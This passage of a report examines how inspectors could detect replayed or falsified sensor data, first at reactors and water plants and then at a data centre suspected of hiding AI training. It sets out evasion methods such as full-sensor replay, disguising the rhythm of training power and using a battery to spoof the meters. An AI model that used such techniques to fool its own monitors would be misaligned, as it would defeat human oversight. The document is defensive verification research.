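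Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short summary and then tries to rebuild the original. Its input was the last ten seconds of all nine signals. It was trained only on normal operation, so it rebuilt normal readings well but unfamiliar combinations badly, and a large error raised an alarm. The training and test data came from 47 operating cycles of about 90 minutes each and 24 emergency shutdowns.

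At the chosen threshold, the detector classified 96 to 98 per cent of the seconds correctly in the six replay tests and 97 per cent in normal data. A second program identified which signals were false and correctly marked at least 95 per cent of each replayed stretch.

The first of these results is weaker than it looks if the percentages cover all 800 seconds of each test record. Only 100 of those seconds were false, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 87.5 per cent. With a higher threshold, accuracy in the test with one false signal fell to 86 per cent, which is about the same. The false alarms would also be a problem in routine use, because three per cent of normal seconds adds up to 43 minutes a day.

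The program that identified the false signals used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among its contributors. It divided the detector's error among the signals. An inspector could use these shares to decide which instrument to open first. But the calculation compares the readings with the normal course of an emergency shutdown, so whoever runs it has to know that a shutdown is under way, which is what the attacker is trying to hide.

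Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, tested the reverse deception, in which false readings showed the reactor shutting down while it was still running at high power. They collected 265,000 seconds of data between August 2022 and June 2023 and trained a network to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead from eight signals. They then replaced one, two or five of the signals with readings from a real shutdown.

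An alarm based on the error in each prediction correctly classified only about 66 to 77 per cent of the seconds in the falsified data. Averaging the errors over the last 5 and the last 60 seconds raised this to 93 per cent, with false alarms in less than 1 per cent of normal seconds. The detector still missed about a fifth of the falsified seconds, mostly at the start, before the power shown in the false data began to fall.

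Dahm and colleagues also tested some simple rules, such as whether the reported rate of change agreed with the change in the neutron count. When they falsified only the count, every reading that the network had flagged broke this rule. When they falsified the rate of change to match, none did, but about a quarter of the flagged readings broke a second rule, which compared the rate of change with the movement of the control rods. When they falsified the rod positions as well, 94 per cent of the flagged readings broke a third rule, because the false positions created a new contradiction with the live signals that show whether the rods are moving.

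### Were the test replays too easy?

In one Purdue experiment, Vasili and colleagues deliberately did not falsify the three signals that show whether each control rod is moving in, moving out or standing still, so that the detector could compare them with the false readings. In the other, Dahm and colleagues also left the rod-movement signals alone. But a host that controlled the plant could replay all the signals from the same period, and they would then agree with each other as they did when recorded.

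The attacks in the tests also concealed or imitated an emergency shutdown, one of the sharpest changes a reactor goes through. A host that was secretly making plutonium would be more likely to run the reactor steadily and replay a recording of another steady period to the inspector. Dahm and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detection software. Under a treaty, the host may have examined that software before allowing it on the site, and could practice the attack on a copy.

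Dahm and colleagues acknowledge that false data cannot be detected if they closely match the software's predictions. They argue that such data do no harm, because an attack affects the reactor's safety only once the false readings differ substantially from the true ones. That argument makes sense for an operator but does not help a treaty inspector. If every signal is false, the readings can differ enormously from the true values and still match the predictions, because the software has no true reading to compare them with.

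A digital twin, a detailed computer model that runs alongside a plant and updates itself from the plant's sensors, might provide better predictions. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) built one for the Purdue reactor and kept it synchronised through a full operating cycle (*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*). They say such a model must be able to detect anomalies in several signals at once, and they present their results as groundwork for evaluating that and other uses.

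The host could also use a digital twin. Li warns in *Passive Methods for Detection of Subtle Process Variations* that simulators for many critical systems, including reactors and chemical plants, are openly available and can generate false data that obey the laws of physics.

### Replaying every sensor

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested what happens when an attacker replays the readings from every sensor. They used data from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and from a real test plant in Singapore with 82. Both datasets included physical attacks, such as tampering with pumps and valves. The attacker hid each attack by replaying readings from the same hour on an earlier day, which preserved the daily cycle.

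Without replay, an autoencoder detected 60 per cent of the attacked readings in the simulated network and 68 per cent in the test plant, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When the attacker replayed readings from every sensor, detection fell to zero in the network and to 7 per cent in the plant.

| Experiment | What the attacker falsified | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasili and colleagues, research reactor | Up to six of nine signals | At least 95% of each replayed stretch | 3% of normal seconds |
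| Dahm and colleagues, research reactor | Up to five of eight signals | About 80% of falsified seconds | Less than 1% of normal seconds |
| Erba and colleagues, simulated water network | All 43 sensors | None | 1% of normal readings |
| Erba and colleagues, water test plant | All 82 sensors | 7% of attacked readings | 1% of normal readings |

These experiments used different plants and detectors, so the difference between the reactor and the water systems has more than one possible cause. But Erba and colleagues also tested partial replays on the same data and got the same pattern. In the simulated network, replaying fewer than about 40 of the 43 sensors usually caused more alarms than no replay, because the recorded readings contradicted the live ones. Two other types of neural network gave similar results.

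However, an attacker who replayed only the sensors connected to one controller in the simulated network reduced detection from 60 to 36 per cent. In the test plant, replaying as few as three well-chosen sensors helped to hide an attack. A few sensors with genuine readings can therefore protect the rest only if they measure something closely related to what the host wants to hide.

Erba and colleagues also found that software could generate false readings that passed learned detectors. These readings were no better than a full replay when the attacker controlled every sensor, but much better when the attacker controlled only some. The generated readings passed several kinds of detector, and in a live trial at the test plant they concealed every manipulation the researchers tried. An inspector should not take a low anomaly score as evidence that readings are genuine.

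The detector also raised two false alarms during seven hours of normal running in the live trial, each lasting ten minutes. At that rate, an inspectorate would have to explain about seven a day for a single plant.

Blakely and colleagues tested four types of detector on data from a liquid sodium loop at Argonne National Laboratory. The loop imitates part of a reactor but contains no nuclear fuel. They altered the data in 12 ways and measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked reading gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Across 243 tests, the average AUC was 0.656. The best type, which looks for sudden changes in a signal's statistics, averaged 0.785, while the autoencoder averaged 0.580.

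One attack rounded the readings to fewer digits and added artificial noise. The change detector sometimes scored these readings as more normal than the real ones, giving an AUC below 0.5, because rounding had removed the small fluctuations that the detector measured. A chi-squared test with no lower limit has the same weakness. A detector for treaty data should raise an alarm when readings are unusually quiet as well as unusually disturbed.

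The researchers also found that networks trained on long steady periods learned to predict nearly constant values and could not distinguish an attack from ordinary noise. For three of the four detectors, they therefore discarded about 80 to 90 per cent of the steady data and trained on periods of change. This may work poorly for a treaty monitor in a storage hall, where the data include few periods of change.

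### Machine review of surveillance pictures

Inspectorates are adopting machine learning mainly to save reviewers' time. In January 2025 the IAEA held a workshop in Vienna on how artificial intelligence could make safeguards more efficient and effective. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to speed up review of the agency's growing stock of surveillance pictures, using large general-purpose models that handle both images and text.

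Euratom is introducing a tool that reduces the number of events people have to review by 98 per cent while still finding everything important, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026). The centre, the European Commission's research service, developed the tool.

Neither inspectorate appears to have published a test of such tools against replayed pictures. A tool that selects unusual activity would probably discard a recording of a quiet hall, just as it should discard genuine pictures of one. People could check a random sample of the discarded pictures, but they would also see a quiet hall in a good replay, so the pictures need a separate check for repetition.

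An ordinary computer can look for replayed pictures by comparing every picture in a camera's archive with every other. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces 52,560 a year, which make about 1.4 billion pairs. Two genuine pictures of a motionless hall differ slightly in almost every pixel because of random noise in the image sensor. A picture that the host has copied from the archive will match its original far more closely, unless the camera compresses its pictures so heavily that the noise disappears.

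The comparison would miss a photograph hung in front of the lens, because the camera adds fresh noise each time it photographs the print. The inspector could catch this by looking for changes that should have occurred in the real hall, such as daylight moving across the floor. In a windowless store where nothing moves, there may be no such changes unless the inspector causes them.

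## A worked design for monitoring a data centre

A data centre's power draw, heat and network traffic change constantly, so an inspector has more to check than at a store where nothing moves. The host also has plenty of normal readings to record.

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every AI training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. One declared site has 8,000 AI chips, and its host says it uses them only for *inference*, running finished models to answer users' requests. Each chip can carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and sustains 40 per cent of that. A secret run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take the whole site 36 days. The host would have to make training look like inference for those five weeks, and it could do this by replaying recordings of real inference from earlier months.

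### Sensors in the recent proposals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six ways to check compliance with rules on AI. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The others use security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, and outside sensors such as power meters. Cameras would supplement these. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest that inspectors install their own cameras and aim them at the chips, to show that nobody removes, adds or alters any. They also suggest joint monitoring of the site's gates, which they think is feasible within two years.

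The chips' own readings are easy to collect and to fake. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their program sampled these once a second and distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. But the host's software reads these values out, and in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn that a host could replay the readings of a permitted job while a hidden one runs. They add that no improvement to the program would detect the replay.

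Rahman and Tajdari propose protecting the path from the counters, signing the readings with a key held in hardware, including a nonce, and verifying the monitoring software when it starts. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cable of a single chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Each probe would need its own tamper protection, and this site would need 8,000 of them. A few dozen meters on the cables that feed whole rows of racks would be more practical.

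### What a power meter can detect

During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, so their combined power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for this rhythm with a method borrowed from sonar. The method splits the record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and finds the strongest path across the pieces that changes frequency only slowly. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest windows. The meter has to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

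They then tried eight ways to disguise a run. Only large random changes in the amount of work per step defeated the method. The best version hid 73 per cent of five-minute windows and left 13 per cent of runs undetected after a day. For nearly all of those runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would not flag them however long it ran. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed for training. At that rate, the 36-day run would take about 70 days.

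These results come from simulated power data, and the simulated host did not tamper with the meter. A real host might not need to tamper with it. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a battery between the meter and the chips could flatten the rhythm without slowing the training. With suitable controls, the battery could also make the current follow a recording of last month's inference, so the meter would take fresh, correctly signed measurements of a replay. A second meter, either between the battery and the chips or on the battery itself, would expose this.

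A battery cannot hide a lasting difference in average power. With the simulation's settings, a chip and its overhead draw about 1,020 watts during training and 680 during inference. The site would use 8.1 megawatts while the recording showed 5.4. To keep up the deception for weeks, the host would need another source for the extra 2.7 megawatts or have to slow the training. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

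### Old answers presented as new work

The host also has to account for what its chips produce. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device on every link between the site and the outside world. It hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the host stores the originals. The inspector can later pick any hash and require the host to send the original to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one with probability

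1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if one in a thousand is false.

A replay could pass this check. While its chips train, the host could send last month's questions and answers, which came from genuine inference, through the device again. The inspector could find exact copies by comparing hashes, without reading the text, but changing one character produces a different hash. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicates and making the outputs depend on a value supplied by the inspector. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. If the inspector issued a new seed every hour as a nonce for the computation, and later re-ran a sample of answers, old answers would not match.

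The host could still produce fresh answers with fewer resources and use the spare capacity for training. For example, it might calculate with shorter numbers, which takes less energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work an inspector could not rule out from total energy use. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's entire capacity for its declared type of calculation, and one schedule hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The inspector could reduce the worst case to 0.059 times that capacity by re-running the declared work under the observed operating conditions and imposing further restrictions.

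If those fractions applied to this site, the forbidden run would take 35 days on 0.41 of its capacity and about eight months on 0.059. An energy total alone would therefore be almost useless here, but it becomes useful when the inspector can also re-run samples of the work.

The network devices make it harder to send the results of a hidden run off site, but they do not prevent the run. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone guards the building, since otherwise a worker could carry the trained model out on a disk.

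### What a chip's signature proves

For remote attestation, the inspector picks a chip and sends it a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with a hash of its system software, using a secret key embedded in its hardware. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against a list of approved versions.

A correct report shows that a device with this chip's key has just replied. If the chip's *secure boot*, which blocks unapproved system software from starting, works, the report also shows which system software is running. But the same approved software can run training or inference, so the report does not show what the chip is working on. Baker and colleagues propose that chips also sign certificates listing the code and data behind each result. A limited version exists, but it is harder to ensure that the host cannot leave out a certificate.

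Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced features of this kind. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

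The time a chip takes to reply to a server can limit how far away it is. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away by cable. A radio link is faster and would raise the limit to 750 kilometres. The host can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the distances from several servers, and cautions that indirect routes and congestion make the estimate less precise.

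The check assumes that only the chip has its key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key, because a host that extracted it could use another machine near the server to reply while the chip worked elsewhere. The paper adds that a nearby server can locate the chip much more precisely. Even with a server at the site fence, an unexplained extra millisecond in the chip's signing time would look like 100 kilometres of cable, so the test could show that a chip was in the right region but not that it was in the declared hall.

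An auditor can also check where chips are by directing a live video tour of the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as relatively established and suggests that using such checks to enforce export controls would also test them for broader AI agreements.

### The plan for the site

The table combines these proposals with defences from nuclear monitoring.

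| Equipment | Defence | Replay it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on each row of racks | Measures and signs inside one sealed enclosure around the cable; includes a counter and a nonce | Stored readings sent again | A battery that makes the real current follow a recording |
| Test heater beside the racks | Switches on in a secret pattern | A battery that follows a fixed recording | A battery controller that detects the heater and adds its pattern |
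| Thermometers and flow meters on cooling pipes; power meter outside the fence | Separate cables, keys and makers | A replay of the row meters alone | Training slowed to match the declared power |
| Cameras on racks and gates | Signed pictures; lamps that change at random | Stored pictures, or a photograph before the lens | Different work on chips that never move |
| Network devices | Hashes with arrival times; hourly seeds | Old answers sent as new | Fresh answers from fewer chips |
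| Chip reports | Signature and nonce | Old reports | False readings from compromised software |

The heater physically tests whether the power meters' readings reflect the live load. If a row of 400 chips draws 270 kilowatts, a 10-kilowatt heater adds about 4 per cent. A battery programmed to reproduce a recording would compensate for the heater, so the heater's pattern would be missing from the readings. The host can defeat this test by measuring the heater's supply cable, so the inspector also needs the second meter close to the chips.

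The inspector can estimate total power separately from the cooling water, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Water flowing at about 130 litres a second warms by 10°C when it carries away 5.4 megawatts. At the same flow, training at 8.1 megawatts would warm it by 15°C. A host could increase the flow to bring the temperature down, so the inspector measures both flow and temperature. The water's temperature changes far too slowly to show a one-second rhythm, so this check can expose a false power total but cannot identify training that draws the declared amount.

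Tobisch and colleagues name data centres as a possible use for their room of moving mirrors. But technicians in a working hall open racks and replace parts all the time, so the method would better suit a locked room for the inspector's own equipment. The cooling sensors should not send their data through that room, because one hidden flaw there could then expose both sets of readings to the host.

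### How often to challenge

Challenges should come at random times. The inspector's computer can decide every second, with a chance of one in 1,800, whether to send one. They will then average one every 30 minutes, and the host learns nothing from how long it has waited. If a replay lasts for a time *T* and the average gap is *G*, the chance that at least one challenge arrives during the replay is

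1 − e^(−*T*/*G*)

The chance of catching a two-hour replay is 1 − e⁻⁴, or 98 per cent. If each challenge exposed only 80 per cent of replays, the chance would fall to 96 per cent.

| What the host hides | Duration | Average gap for a 95% chance | Average gap for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a few chips | 10 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| A short job | 2 hours | 40 minutes | 26 minutes |
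| A day of training | 24 hours | 8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| The full 10²⁵ run | 36 days | 12 days | 7.8 days |

The camera lamps should therefore change every two or three minutes, which costs almost nothing. The heater could run three to five times a day, enough to catch most replays within a day of starting.

The inspector can collect reports from a random sample of chips. Suppose the inspector questions 20 randomly chosen chips an hour and the host has secretly moved 80 of the 8,000 elsewhere. The chance of picking at least one missing chip is 18 per cent in an hour and 99 per cent in a day. Picking a missing chip reveals the removal only if nothing else can answer in its place.

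A host might pause its training whenever it noticed a challenge. Each request to a meter should therefore cover the previous ten minutes of readings as well as a new one. The meter has already signed and chained those earlier readings, so the host cannot replace them.

### When to raise an alarm

Suppose an inspectorate challenges 50 such sites once an hour, or 438,000 times a year. If it sets the threshold three standard deviations from normal, an honest site will fail 0.135 per cent of tests. That would produce about 590 false alarms a year, or nearly 12 per site. Staff would have to investigate more than one a day, and would soon expect every alarm to be false.

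Requiring two failures in a row reduces the number to 438,000 × 0.00135², or about one a year, if the failures are independent. They often won't be, because a heatwave or a faulty network link can spoil several tests. If one failure raised the chance of another to 10 per cent, there would be about 59 double failures a year. The second test should use a different instrument where possible, so that one fault is less likely to spoil both.

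Under the two-failure rule, the host could cheat by ending the replay after one failure, passing the next test, and then restarting the replay. The inspector should therefore also count single failures. If failures at an honest site were independent, it would have 30 or more in a year less than once in 100,000 years, so a count that high would justify a visit.

The power-rhythm test needs its own rule, because a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in five-minute windows means about three alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows. For each one they calculate *p*, roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training, and convert it to

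*e* = 1/(2√*p*)

They multiply these values together and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough to raise the alarm. An ordinary window with *p* = 0.8 multiplies it by 0.56. If the windows of an honest site are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1 per cent, however long the inspector watches.

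But some legitimate work has a regular rhythm too. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of processing a large batch of requests offline. If this test raises an alarm, inspectors should ask about the workload before accusing anyone.

### When the monitors go silent

A host can switch a monitor off in a moment, without the skill needed to replay convincing data for five weeks. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, after the agency's board criticised it for not explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites. Without the cameras the agency could not follow centrifuge production, and reinstalling them later could not recover the records for the missing months.

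After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law, and the agency withdrew its inspectors in early July. In November 2025 the agency reported that it still could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it had estimated at about 440 kilograms before the attacks.

A design cannot prevent this, but it can keep ordinary faults from looking like refusals. Each sensor should have a battery, enough memory for several weeks, and two separate communication links. If both links fail, the sensor keeps recording, and the inspector can check the chained record once a link returns. Any gap that remains in the record means the sensor itself stopped.

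The parties should agree in advance what each length of silence will lead to. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to unclear evidence, from requests for clarification and focused investigation to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown, and partial penalties. For this site, the schedule might be:

| Silence | Response |
|---|---|
| One missed reply | Another challenge within ten minutes, over the other link |
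| One hour | The host explains; the inspector checks the meter outside the fence |
| Eight hours | Inspectors visit within two days, examine the enclosures and count the chips |
| Three days | The host switches the chips off until monitoring resumes |
| Refusal of a visit or shutdown | The other parties treat it as a violation |

The last rule matters most, because without it a host could keep refusing for as long as the argument lasted. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice already allows inspectors to presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. They also cite arms-control experience to support a permanent commission of experts, which could resolve accidental faults before they became disputes.

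Short outages help a secret training run very little. If the host could claim two eight-hour faults a month without consequences, it would need 54 months to accumulate the 864 hours the run requires. But the host could remove chips or alter a sensor in a single outage, so inspectors have to visit after a long one even if every reading has returned to normal.

### A hostile acceptance test

Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the equipment, then having expert attackers try to defeat it, before manufacturing it in quantity. For this site, a test team would play the role of the host at a working data centre, with several months to practise and the advantages of the state adversary that Tolk and Zendel describe. Its attacks should include each deception in the last column of the plan, combinations of them, and well-timed power cuts.

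The team also needs the detection software. In the last of Rahman and Tajdari's five rounds of testing, attackers who knew how the detector worked evaded it up to 94 per cent of the time. One method used a copy of the detector and replaced training with other work whenever the copy began to detect the training. After retraining, the detector caught every trick included in the retraining, but only 43 to 87 per cent of similar tricks that were left out. A system that passed would therefore need another test after each important change.

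The reviewers should not know which weeks contain attacks. If they catch every one of 29 independent attempts, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten similar attempts would succeed. To lower that limit to one in twenty, they would have to catch all of 59 attempts. Neither figure covers attacks that the team didn't think of.

Thirteen weeks of hourly challenges would provide 2,184 tests. If nobody cheated, the alarm rule should produce about three single failures, and ten or more would suggest that the threshold was wrong. The host should certify the equipment during the same period, checking that nobody could use it to steal the site's models.

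No published trial has tested such a complete system in this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now. It also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. They considered this not yet feasible. Until a system passes a hostile test, inspectors should use its readings to decide where to visit, but should not visit less often because the readings look normal.
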